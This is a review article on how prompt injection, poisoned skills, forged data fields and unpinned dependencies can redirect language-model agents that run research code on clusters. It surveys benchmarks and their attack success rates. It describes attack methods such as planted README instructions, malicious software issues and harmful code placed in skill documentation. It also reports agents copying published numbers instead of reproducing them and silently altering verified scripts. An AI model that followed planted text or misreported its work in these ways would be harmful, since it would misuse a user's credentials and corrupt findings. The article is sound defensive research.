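# Prompt injection and untracked dependencies in language-model agents that run code for research

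## How research agents run code, and what they take in from outside

A language-model agent is a large language model with tools, such as a command line or a web search. It chooses an action, sees the result and continues until it has finished its task. Researchers now use these agents for much of the computing around a study, which may include installing software, fetching data, running the analysis and working out why a run failed. The agent works on a laptop or a shared cluster, usually with the researcher's own permissions. To do any of this, it has to read text, load data and run programs that come from strangers.

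That material brings two hazards. Prompt injection is text that someone places where the agent will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. An untracked dependency is a package, model or dataset that a run uses although nobody declared it, fixed its version or checked its origin. Either can lead an agent to do things its user did not ask for, such as sending a credential to an outsider or basing a published figure on altered code. How serious the danger is depends a good deal on what the agent reads, when it reads it, and what it can access at that moment.

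### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, for instance to list the files in a directory. The harness runs each requested command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes its answer to the user, which can come after hundreds of tool calls.

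The model only turns text into text. It runs no code itself, and anything that touches the disk or the network passes through the harness, the software layer around the model. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, calls this layer the "agentic harness", which supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) similarly defines the harness as the interface that determines which actions the agent can take and what information it gets back.

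The split between model and harness matters for safety because a rule can be given to the model as text or enforced by the harness. The University of Southern California's computing centre does both, according to USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*. At the start of every session, the model reads a text file that explains the cluster and names the directories to avoid. The centre describes this file as guidance rather than a hard stop. The harness also has fixed rules that block certain actions, such as reading the user's private SSH keys, which are credentials for connecting to other machines.

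Tool output can also carry planted instructions. Each message in a Codex prompt has a role that indicates its weight, and system and developer messages rank above the user's. When the model opens a README file with a shell command, the harness labels the file's text as tool output, adds it to the same list as the user's request, and sends it to the model again with later queries. The model still reads that text in one sequence with everything else, which is partly why planted instructions can work. Instructions can also get lost in long runs. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the prompt grows too long, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early on, which could include a researcher's opening request to install nothing new.

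### Where such agents already work

In genomics the practice has acquired a name. Corpas, Guio and Fatumo (2026), in *Agentic genomics*, define it as the use of autonomous, model-driven agents to "discover, plan, execute, and iteratively refine" multi-step genomic analyses. They set four conditions, all of them necessary:

- the agent makes decisions during the run instead of following a fixed workflow;
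- it works within a structured library of validated operations, called skills;
- it evaluates intermediate results and changes its approach accordingly;
- the researcher directs it in natural language.

They also propose testing a system by giving it the same input but disturbing an intermediate result. If the system does not change its plan, they consider it ordinary automation. In their example, an agent searches the sequenced genes of a child and two parents for disease-causing variants. When the alignment program rejects an index file as incompatible, the agent diagnoses the error, rebuilds the index and continues without asking anyone.

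One surveyed system, AstraZeneca's CellAtria, takes a published paper, extracts the metadata, retrieves the dataset from a public repository and runs a standard single-cell pipeline on it. AutoBA writes and repairs its own analysis code, so it fits the second condition of the definition poorly. A general coding agent such as Claude Code, without a skill library, falls outside the definition entirely, though it can do much of the same work with fewer constraints on what it runs.

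Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, examined logs from a Harvard research supercomputing cluster for 7 July to 1 August 2026, counting a process as agent-driven if it descended from a known agent harness. Agents accounted for 19.5% of the observed users but 55.8% of submitted jobs and 42.7% of GPU hours. They issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people. Per user, agents also ran more commands that install packages or manage software environments, while people mostly dealt with the job scheduler. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that people who run agents may differ from those who don't, so the gap can't be attributed to the agents alone. Still, agents already do a good part of the software installation on this cluster.

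Other sites report agent use without measuring it. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, lists agents that run molecular-dynamics workflows on the Polaris supercomputer and a multi-agent system that has built and repaired more than 200 scientific software packages. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes a single agent that operates four production supercomputers, using only the resources its user may access. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer, states that users already run Claude Code and Codex there and that every command an agent issues runs under the user's personal account.

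### One task from start to finish

Suppose a researcher asks an agent on a university cluster to reproduce the main results of a published paper. The agent reads the paper and the README file in the paper's code repository, builds a software environment, installs packages, downloads the dataset, runs the code, uses the logs to debug it, and writes the results to the research group's shared storage.

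Agents already run research code, and some do it well. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code of 54 published papers, divided into 221 tasks. Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and Codex 62.1%. The archives often lacked dependencies or contained file paths that worked only on the original author's machine. Claude Code repaired every such problem without human help, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks. *PaperRepro* (2026) divides similar work between a setup agent, which inspects the README and source code and installs what they require, and an execution agent, which runs the scripts and debugs them from the logs. Such repairs add risk, because an agent that fills gaps in someone's instructions must decide for itself what to bring in from outside.

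| Step | What enters from outside | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read the paper and README | Text by the authors and by anyone else able to edit the repository | Every file the researcher's account can read |
| Build the environment | A list of required software, often incomplete; documentation and web pages that help fill the gaps | The home directory, its settings and the network |
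| Install packages | Software from public registries, some of which runs during installation | The account's files, credentials and network access |
| Download the dataset | Data, column descriptions and other metadata | Storage, and any access token for the archive |
| Run the code | The authors' scripts and every package they load | The compute allocation, as well as files and network |
| Debug from the logs | Error messages and program output, which can repeat text from the data or a package | The code, the job scheduler and the line to the model provider |
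| Write the results | Files that colleagues or earlier jobs left in the shared directory | Files that other people, and their agents, will read later |

The right-hand column is wide because the agent runs under the researcher's account. NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, tells users that coding agents have the same permissions they do. It recommends a mode that confines the agent's writing to one working directory, but the agent can still read anything its user can. *AI Agents on HPC*, guidance from Aalto Scientific Computing at a Finnish university, warns that starting the agent in a project folder does not necessarily keep it out of the home directory, where API keys and SSH settings are often stored. A container, which packages a program with its own file system, may not help either. Purdue RCAC's *Best practices* warns that containers on its clusters come with the user's real home and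 scratch directories attached and writable.

The table's rows on logs and shared storage are easy to underrate. Much of what logs contain comes from other people's programs, even though they look like the agent's own working notes. Li points out that an agent can't discard logs as untrusted, because they hold the evidence it needs to fix the job. In shared storage, someone else's agent can open a malicious file weeks after it was written, even if the person who wrote it isn't logged in. Many researchers also belong to several projects, so an agent working on one may be able to read another's data.

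### What happens when an agent installs a package

A package manager is a program that looks up a piece of software by name in a registry, works out what other software it needs, and downloads and installs all of it. Python users mostly rely on pip and the registry PyPI, while JavaScript has npm. GitHub's *About the dependency graph* distinguishes direct dependencies, which a project names in its own files, from transitive ones, which are the dependencies of those dependencies. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) reports that AI-written projects declaring three dependencies needed 37 packages on average. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* cites a study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code with its results, did not document their external dependencies. To run such a notebook, our hypothetical agent would have to infer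 the dependencies from the code and the error messages.

Installing a package can itself run code. Some packages arrive as source code, which the user's machine builds by following steps written by the package's author. PyPA's *Secure installs*, from the Python Packaging Authority, which maintains pip, states that pip does not check for remote tampering by default and that installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Users can choose to accept only prebuilt packages. Before version 12, npm automatically ran packages' install scripts, including those of transitive dependencies. *npms defaults are bad* (2026) recounts how an attacker who compromised axios, a JavaScript library, used such a script to put a remote-control program on the machines of people who installed it. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that, from version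 12, npm runs a dependency's install scripts only if the user has explicitly allowed them. With install scripts blocked, the package's ordinary code still runs as soon as the analysis loads it.

Version pins and hashes are two of the standard ways researchers can control exactly what they install. A version pin specifies one release, such as 1.2.3, while an unpinned request accepts whatever is current that day. PyPA's *Repeatable Installs* notes that a pin still relies on the registry to deliver the same file under the same version number. A hash removes some of that reliance because it is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it. In pip's hash-checking mode, the user records the expected hash beforehand and pip rejects a download that does not match. The mode requires a hash for every package, including dependencies of dependencies,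 because a single unchecked package would be enough to let bad code through. PyPI sends a hash with each download link, but PyPA does not count that as protection against tampering, since the hash also comes from the remote server.

A lock file records in one place the packages to install. In Python's standard format, defined in PyPA's *pylock.toml Specification*, it also gives their sources, the hashes of any downloaded archives, and versions where they are stable. In the specification's example, the user asks for cattrs and numpy, and the lock file also lists attrs because cattrs needs it. The installer follows the list and checks each download against its hash.

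These tools ensure only that the software stays the same. A hash computed from a malicious package will match that package every time. If the agent in the reproduction task picks the wrong software and then writes a lock file, the file will preserve the wrong choice. The lock file is still useful because it lets another person see exactly what ran, but someone has to check whether the choice was right.

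### Two meanings of data leakage

Security specialists and statisticians use the phrase "data leakage" for different things, and an agent can cause both in one afternoon.

A confidentiality leak occurs when private data or credentials reach someone who should not have them, and it can happen without an attacker. Aalto Scientific Computing reminds its users that code, file contents and error messages go to the model provider's servers during normal use, so if a log sent to the provider contains a password, the password is sent there too.

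A test-data leak occurs when information from the evaluation data reaches the model or analysis under evaluation and inflates its score. Corpas and colleagues expect this in genomics as public benchmarks enter the systems they are supposed to test. A similar problem arises when agents try to reproduce a paper's results, because the paper contains the answers. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the original PDF to the materials, overall accuracy rose slightly for both agents. But on the ten tasks where missing data or code made reproduction impossible and the correct response was to say so, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3% and Codex's from 100% to 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead. Ten tasks is a small sample, but in any reproduction task, a matching number is weaker evidence that the code produced it if the agent has already read the published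 result.

### Attack, faulty software and plain error

If the shared directory ends up holding a wrong table, an attacker may have planted an instruction in the README that the model followed. The attacker may instead have planted false data or a false description, which is data poisoning. In that case, the agent does what its user asked but uses false information.

The fault can also lie in the software. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches the victim through a dependency the victim installs, so the model doesn't have to read any hostile text. Software can also contain mistakes nobody intended, like the ClawBio skill that once returned normal results for an empty file.

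The agent may equally have made the mistake on its own. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, recount an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. The agent produced a polished figure with values within a few per cent of the reference, but it had silently left out the weighting for the fraction of each grid cell that is land, and nothing raised an error. It had the necessary description of the data, and its script had located the variable for cell area. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, describes a similar problem that develops more slowly. An agent changes the script for step 2 of a project after the researcher has verified it, doesn't tell the researcher, and leaves the result of step 8 out of date.

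The distinction matters because a safeguard against one cause can be useless against another. A filter that catches planted instructions will not detect a malicious package, and a lock file does not prevent a missing weight. The causes also combine. An agent may get a package name slightly wrong by accident, and attackers register near-miss names in public registries to exploit such mistakes.

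## Why an agent with valid permissions can be turned to another's purpose

In a prompt injection attack, the agent reads a planted instruction and uses permissions it properly holds to do something its user never asked for. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a flaw in the operating system.

### From a translation trick to retrieved web pages

Willison (2022), a software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* for attacks on products that join a customer's text to a prewritten prompt. He pointed out that people were already building such products. He discussed an example by Riley Goodside, who had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print something else, and GPT-3 followed that instruction. Willison (2025) credited the term to a Twitter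 user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it four months before he did. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something that embarrasses its maker.

In those early examples the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead place instructions in material the model would retrieve, such as a web page or an email. They called this indirect prompt injection. Some of their tests used mock applications built on GPT-4, with simulated tools for search, email and memory. Others used a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which read web pages containing instructions in hidden comments.

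Bing Chat persuaded a test user to give his name, then offered a link designed to pass the name to the attacker. It also gave false summaries of search results. In the mock applications, one model forwarded the planted text to people in the user's address book. Another saved the text to its memory and followed it again after a reset. Often the attackers only had to state a goal. For instance, the instruction to obtain the user's name included no method of persuasion, so the model generated its own.

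Greshake and colleagues showed that prompt injection was possible against a product in public use, but they published transcripts rather than success rates. In one of their attacks, planted comments could influence GitHub Copilot's code suggestions, though the effect weakened considerably inside larger programs. Later benchmarks measured how often prompt injection succeeds.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

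Suppose the agent in the reproduction task has just opened the repository's README file. What follows happens in four steps:

1. The harness adds the README to the same sequence as the researcher's request, with a marker that shows its role as tool output.
2. Software splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a standard model, as *ASIDE* (2025) explains, instructions and data share the same embeddings. The word "install" starts out as the same numbers whether the researcher or a stranger wrote it.
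3. The model uses the whole sequence to predict the next token, adds that token and repeats. Any passage can affect the prediction.
4. If the finished text is a tool call, the harness runs it unless a fixed rule forbids it. The call doesn't record which passage prompted it.

The role markers have some effect because developers train models to give certain roles more weight, but other features of the text can override this learned tendency. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how models internally represent who is speaking. The study wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers, then trained probes, which are tools for reading a model's internal activity, to recognise the markers. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the role. The study found that when injected text imitates another role, the model represents it as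 that role and gives it that role's privileges. The text's style, its position, or a plain statement about who is speaking can cause this confusion. A README passage that reads like a request from the user may therefore carry a user's weight, even though the harness labelled it as tool output.

Current designs have this weakness, but future ones may not. Researchers have tried several ways to build a boundary between instructions and data into the system. *ASIDE*, for example, proposes giving the two different embeddings.

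### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on databases that use the query language SQL. A carelessly written website may build a query by pasting a visitor's text into a command. If that text contains a fragment of SQL, the database may run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as part of the command.

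Willison first hoped for an equivalent of the fix for SQL injection, with instructions in one field and data in another. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields, and that injection still worked through the data field. Four days after proposing the name "prompt injection", he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered the two-field solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the model architectures of the time.

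Prompt injection and SQL injection both arise when a developer joins trusted and untrusted text. But in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison can encourage false confidence. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce that distinction, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the damage instead of waiting for a cure. He judges that a complete fix may never come, but he has not proved it.

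Unlike a database, which never needs to obey the values it stores, a research agent often has to follow instructions written by strangers. A README may specify which package version to install and which script to run first, and the researcher wants the agent to comply. An agent that ignored every instruction in its data couldn't reproduce the paper. The agent therefore has to judge which of these instructions serve the task, and separating commands from data, as a parameterised query does, can't replace that judgement.

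### The hijacked authorized agent

Li applies the problem to supercomputing. He calls an agent hijacked when something it encounters during normal work makes it act outside its assigned task, even though the user's account permits every action. In his example, a researcher belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to diagnose a failed job in A. A poisoned log leads the agent to read B's files or start an unrelated job. The operating system and job scheduler register only permitted activity by a legitimate user.

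Li assumes that the user launched the agent deliberately, for a specific task, and that its access is valid and correctly configured. He also assumes that the cluster's control software is trustworthy. The attacker has no administrator access and cannot alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. All the attacker can do is influence what the agent reads, runs or receives. These assumptions exclude ordinary break-ins, where the fault would lie with conventional access control. Li lists five footholds that remain:

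- a scientific file, such as a README, a simulation log or a metadata field;
- output connected with the scheduler, such as a job's error messages or an accounting note;
- the description or output of a tool, including servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard;
- shared storage, such as a cache or a collaboration folder;
- another agent that sends messages or prepares intermediate files.

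He then groups a supercomputer's exposed points into five attack surfaces. Shared file systems can hold malicious text until a later agent reads it. An agent that reads scheduler output and logs can probably also run scheduler commands, so a successful attack could use up the project's computing allocation. Tools and software modules can mislead an agent through their descriptions before any of their code runs. Cross-project leakage, the danger in the example of projects A and B, concerns what a hijacked agent can reach more than how the attacker gets in. The last surface is a workflow with several agents, where one might write a file, a second read protected data and a third send that data to an approved model provider, with each step looking ordinary in its own log.

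Li compares these threats with the controls that computing centres already use:

| Existing control | What it verifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login and identity checks | Who the user is | Whether an action came from the user's request or from planted text |
| File permissions and access zones | What the account may use | Whether the current task needs it |
| Scheduler accounting and quotas | How much the account has used | Whether the user asked for that use |
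| Separation of users' processes, files and network traffic | Isolation between users | Redirection within one user's own session |
| File and network auditing | Data moving through monitored channels | Disclosure through an approved channel, such as a normal request to a model provider |
| Logs of each agent's actions | What the agent chose to do | Whether it was following the task or planted text |

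None of these controls records what the user asked the agent to do. Li therefore wants agent software to limit access to what the task requires, and to label each piece of text with its source. He leaves open how users should define a task when research is exploratory. An agent investigating an odd result may have a good reason to open a file that nobody mentioned at the start. A definition broad enough to allow that would also leave room for an attack.

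Li's position paper reports no attack rates, tests no particular model and presents no complete defence. His benchmark, TaskBound, which was still under development in July 2026, is meant to supply measurements. Each test will pair a user's task with an explicit policy on what the agent may do, and ordinary code will check for violations. The tests will cover scheduler commands, access to project files and silent changes to scientific parameters or data filters. They should show whether an agent finishes its work, whether planted text redirects it, and whether a defence helps without making the agent useless.

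### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simpler test for data theft. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world.

The reproduction task meets all three conditions. The agent can read the researcher's login keys and the group's unpublished data, it reads text written by strangers at nearly every step, and it needs a network connection to install packages. Almost any connection can carry data out. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) notes that even a request for an image can leak private information, because the web address can include it.

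An attack can fail even when the conditions are met, because models don't always respond in the same way. Willison (2025) claims only that there is a very good chance a model will follow the injected instructions. But he lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Vendors fixed nearly all of these promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by. Willison argues that removing one of the conditions is the only reliable way to prevent such theft, and that the outgoing route is generally the easiest to remove. On a cluster, a researcher could cut most network access once the downloads finish, but an agent that uses a remote model still needs its connection to the provider.

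### A false result needs no outgoing channel

Closing the outgoing route doesn't make the model less likely to follow planted text. Suppose the README in the reproduction task tells the agent to drop certain rows before the analysis and presents this as routine cleaning. The agent reads one project file, filters another and saves the resulting table in the correct folder. No private data is involved and nothing leaves the cluster, but the attack has succeeded if the attacker wanted to change the published number.

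In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) describe a scenario in which text in a dataset's README causes an agent to silently exclude inconvenient rows. The finished paper would show no sign of this. Someone would have to inspect a detailed record of the run, and Feng and Liu say most current systems don't keep an adequate one. They present the scenario as a warning and report no actual case. A close precedent is the false summaries that Greshake and colleagues obtained from Bing Chat, where the attacker also corrupted the task the user had requested.

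Li's model also fits this case awkwardly. The agent uses only the files its task requires, so limiting its access to those files would not stop the attack. TaskBound's planned checks for silent changes to data filters would be more relevant.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, acknowledges that his three conditions cover only the theft of data. He welcomed a broader rule from the company Meta. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session:

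- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change state, for instance by writing files, or communicate externally.

Willison soon objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may cause harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to such systems could alter only things of little importance. On that reading, a research group's shared results folder might count as sensitive, and an agent that reads a stranger's README and writes to the folder would need supervision.

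But Meta says the rule does not protect against misinformation in an agent's response, which it classes as a lower-consequence outcome. One of Meta's example designs is a research assistant that browses the web from a sandbox (an environment that restricts what it can reach) and has little access to private information. That assistant would satisfy the rule and could still return a false finding. A wrong answer may be a small problem for a travel assistant, but it is more serious in research because other people cite and build on the findings.

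A taxonomy written for science gives false findings much more prominence. In *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026) divide threats into those that arise while a model is in use and those that arise during its training. The first group contains manipulation of scientific claims, breaches of confidentiality, evasion of ethical safeguards and disruption of computing resources. The second contains corrupted training data, hidden biases that a trigger activates, distorted literature retrieval and manipulation of the research pipeline. Li mostly covers the first group because he excludes training-time poisoning.

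Chaturvedi and colleagues define manipulated claims so broadly that the category includes chemical compounds a model invents by mistake, without any attacker. They also class distorted retrieval as a training-time threat, which fits agents poorly because an agent may fetch a corrupted paper halfway through a task. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of possible harms than as a guide to their causes. Evidence is also scarce, since their survey found almost no science-specific benchmarks for data poisoning, backdoors or attacks that exhaust computing resources.

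### Why researchers cannot simply avoid untrusted content

*Agentic AI and Security* advises programmers to keep agents away from content that the public can write, and to approve a list of sources. A programmer who needs only official documentation can follow this advice fairly easily. But Feng and Liu write that for research agents, "the corpus is the input". A literature review has to include papers by strangers, and a reproduction has to use the original authors' files. Approving a well-known archive helps only a little if anyone can deposit data there.

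The logs that Li says an agent must read pose the same problem. A filter that removed every instruction from them could also remove the compiler's advice on how to fix the build.

Feng and Liu point out that a researcher who reviews an agent's finished script must first reconstruct the reasoning behind it, which can take nearly as much effort as writing the script. Under deadline pressure, people tend to skim. A strange login may eventually reveal a leaked password, but a slightly wrong coefficient in a new study may look plausible, and there may be no known answer to compare it with.

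### Were compromised dependencies not dangerous already?

Running a stranger's code has always been dangerous. A malicious package gives its author whatever access the installing account has, whether a person or an agent typed the command. Greshake and colleagues concede that, in their attack on code completion, a package the programmer imports can already run code. They think injection made the attack harder to detect, because the planted text sat in a comment that automated tests could not find and only manual code review could.

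Agents change the situation in at least two further ways. First, text that used to be harmless can now lead to action. An ordinary analysis script may only print a malicious column description, whereas an agent may act on it. Second, the attacker doesn't have to foresee every detail of the victim's computer, because a model can work out how to pursue a stated goal, as the 2023 demonstrations showed.

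The other change is the loss of the pause before a person runs a command. A researcher installing software by hand might notice a strange instruction and stop to ask a colleague. Agents issue commands much faster than people do, as the logs from the Harvard cluster showed, and software makers are also removing requests for approval. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic has made auto mode, which spares users from approving each action, the default in Claude Code on several plans. This loss is easy to overstate, since few researchers ever read the source code of the packages they installed. The pause gave them a chance to notice an oddity in the request, such as an unfamiliar package name, but it offered little protection against a familiar package with altered contents.

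The objection is strongest when the attacker wrote the repository. If the agent will run that person's scripts with the researcher's full permissions, a planted instruction gives the attacker little extra power. A planted instruction matters more when the attacker can supply only text, perhaps by editing a dataset description or getting a line into a log. It can also matter when the scripts run inside a sandbox but the agent works outside it, because the scripts' output still reaches the agent.

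## Experiments with planted instructions and false data

To measure how often agents act on planted material, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, alter something it will read while doing it, and record what it does. Reported success rates range from under 1% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers planted and what they counted as a success.

### The standard design

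The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* has the usual structure. The researchers give the agent a legitimate task, fixing a bug, and add a malicious instruction to something it will read for that task, such as the issue description, a code comment or the README. They then score whether the agent resisted the instruction, whether it fixed the bug and whether it detected the attack.

The bug-fix score matters because an agent that refused all work would resist every attack. For the same reason, *RepoGuardBench* measures both repair work and resistance to attacks, over 2,340 runs of coding agents that use open-weight models.

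Two benchmarks from 2024 test agents in simulations. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) imitates Slack, a cloud drive, an email account, a bank and a travel service. InjecAgent (Zhan et al.) uses synthetic tools, according to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026). Some newer benchmarks use real code. *Trojan Horse* (2026) builds each test repository from an open-source project and bases the agent's task on that project's issues and history.

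The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the planted content had its intended effect. If that effect is an action, such as deleting a file, ordinary code can check whether the file is gone. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) argues for such checks because an agent may write that it can't comply and run the code anyway. If the effect is on text, such as the conclusion of a research report, researchers may have another language model grade the run, then compare a sample of its grades with a person's. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

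### Agents that write and run code

CIBER, published in February 2026, covers two agents that turn a request into code and run it, OpenInterpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter. Ba and colleagues took 25 risky scenarios from an existing dataset, such as listing sensitive files, and ran 57,000 tests in containers. They attacked through the user's request, the conversation history, the system prompt and tool results. Only the tool results correspond closely to the untrusted content in a research task. They counted an attack as a success if a check of the container found a real effect, such as an altered file or a new process, and as an attempt if the agent agreed but nothing happened.

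When Ba and colleagues phrased the harmful request in natural language, attacks through tool results succeeded in 71.8% of tests on average, compared with 59.4% for direct requests and 73.3% for a faked conversation history. Newer models were not reliably safer. In OpenInterpreter, the overall attack success rate was 63.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 69.3% for the more capable GPT-4o and 48.0% for GPT-5-mini.

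The 71.8% figure is a poor measure of what planted text can do. In OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers replaced the model's code with malicious code, so the model had no chance to refuse. That agent's 76.5% average mostly reflects its sandbox and its filter for forbidden code. In OpenInterpreter, the researchers put the malicious content in a tool's results and the model had to write the harmful code itself. The average there was 65.5%. The models are also old by now. Because CIBER has no score for useful work, a low attack rate could come from an agent that does its tasks badly.

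Two comparisons within CIBER are more informative. Ba and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo in both OpenInterpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter. A faked history succeeded in 87.1% of tests in the first and 66.9% in the second, so the software around the model changed the success rate by about 20 points. They also expressed the same harmful operations in three ways. Finished code succeeded in 48.4% of tests, a plain request in 55.6% and a step-by-step description of the code in 62.5%. Ba and colleagues think the descriptions did best because they read like an ordinary programming task and contain no code for a filter to catch.

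### Malicious requests in ordinary software issues

Software projects keep public lists of issues, where anyone can report a bug or ask for a feature. Developers now hand these issues to agents to fix. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested what happens when the issue is malicious. According to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, they began with six legitimate issues from two Python projects, one of which was SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. From these they wrote 696 adversarial variants, which combined four families of unsafe action with six delivery formats. They ran every variant on six pairings of agent and model, a total of 4,176 runs.

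*IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, across Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard. The rate was highest for Codex Desktop, at 79.2%. All of the rejections came from the models rather than from the agents' own software.

These rates are high partly because a user who tells an agent to fix an issue has asked it to do what the issue describes. The agent can't treat the text as mere data, so it has to notice that one part of the request is unreasonable. All 696 variants derive from six issues in two projects, so they provide narrower evidence than 696 unrelated issues would, and agents may respond differently to other kinds of issue.

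### Harmful code presented as an example

Instead of making a request, an attacker can also supply something for the agent to copy. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this with skills, the packaged operations that genomics agents also rely on. Agents tend to treat the code examples in a skill's documentation as the correct way to do the job. Qu and colleagues hid harmful lines in such examples and in configuration templates. An agent working on a matching task may copy the example into its own code and run it.

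They wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and used a model to expand them to 1,070 across 15 attack categories. Each test began with a routine request to process a file. For comparison, they also wrote openly malicious instructions telling the agent to perform an extra action. These failed in all 1,070 attempts, whereas the documentation attacks had what the paper calls bypass rates of 11.6% to 33.5%. Bagmar and Saraf repeat this contrast in their paper.

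The two results are not directly comparable. Qu and colleagues tested the open instructions only on Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6, their best-defended setup, and counted the runs in which the agent executed the harmful code. The bypass rate covers eight setups and includes runs in which the agent wrote harmful code without executing it. On Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the agent executed the code from the documentation in 25 of 1,070 runs (2.3%). That rate is still clearly more than zero, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures.

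| Harness | Model | Wrote or ran harmful code | Ran it | Run failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
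| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

Codex has the lowest bypass rate, but 61% of its runs crashed or timed out (last column), and Qu and colleagues kept those runs in the denominator. Among the 417 Codex runs that finished, the agent wrote or ran harmful code in about 30%. The same calculation for MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands gives 76%. These figures are rough because the unfinished runs might have turned out differently, but Codex's low bypass rate is only weak evidence that it resists the attack.

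The harness had a large effect. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code in 2.4% of tests in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands, which has no defences of its own. This seems at odds with IssueTrojanBench, where the harnesses blocked nothing. Perhaps a harness's standing instructions can make a model more cautious even when the harness itself blocks nothing, but neither study tested this.

Only one malicious skill succeeded with all three models in Claude Code. It added a software source controlled by the attacker to a package manager's settings, a short change that the models treated as routine setup. All the tests assume that the agent has already loaded the malicious skill, so the success rates don't account for how often an agent would load it. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) examines attacks with another aim, in which instructions in project documentation cause private data to leak.

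### Forged data fields

The attacks discussed so far make the agent do something its user never requested. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that leave the task unchanged but forge the facts the agent relies on to do it.

When a tool fetches an email, it returns a record with several fields. The agent can reasonably trust the sender's address, which the mail service fills in, but it should not trust the body, which the sender writes. Punctuation such as quotation marks and brackets marks where each field starts and stops. An attacker can imitate this punctuation in the body of an email so that part of it resembles a second email from a colleague. Ordinary software still parses the record as one email, but a language model may read it as two and treat one of them as written by the colleague.

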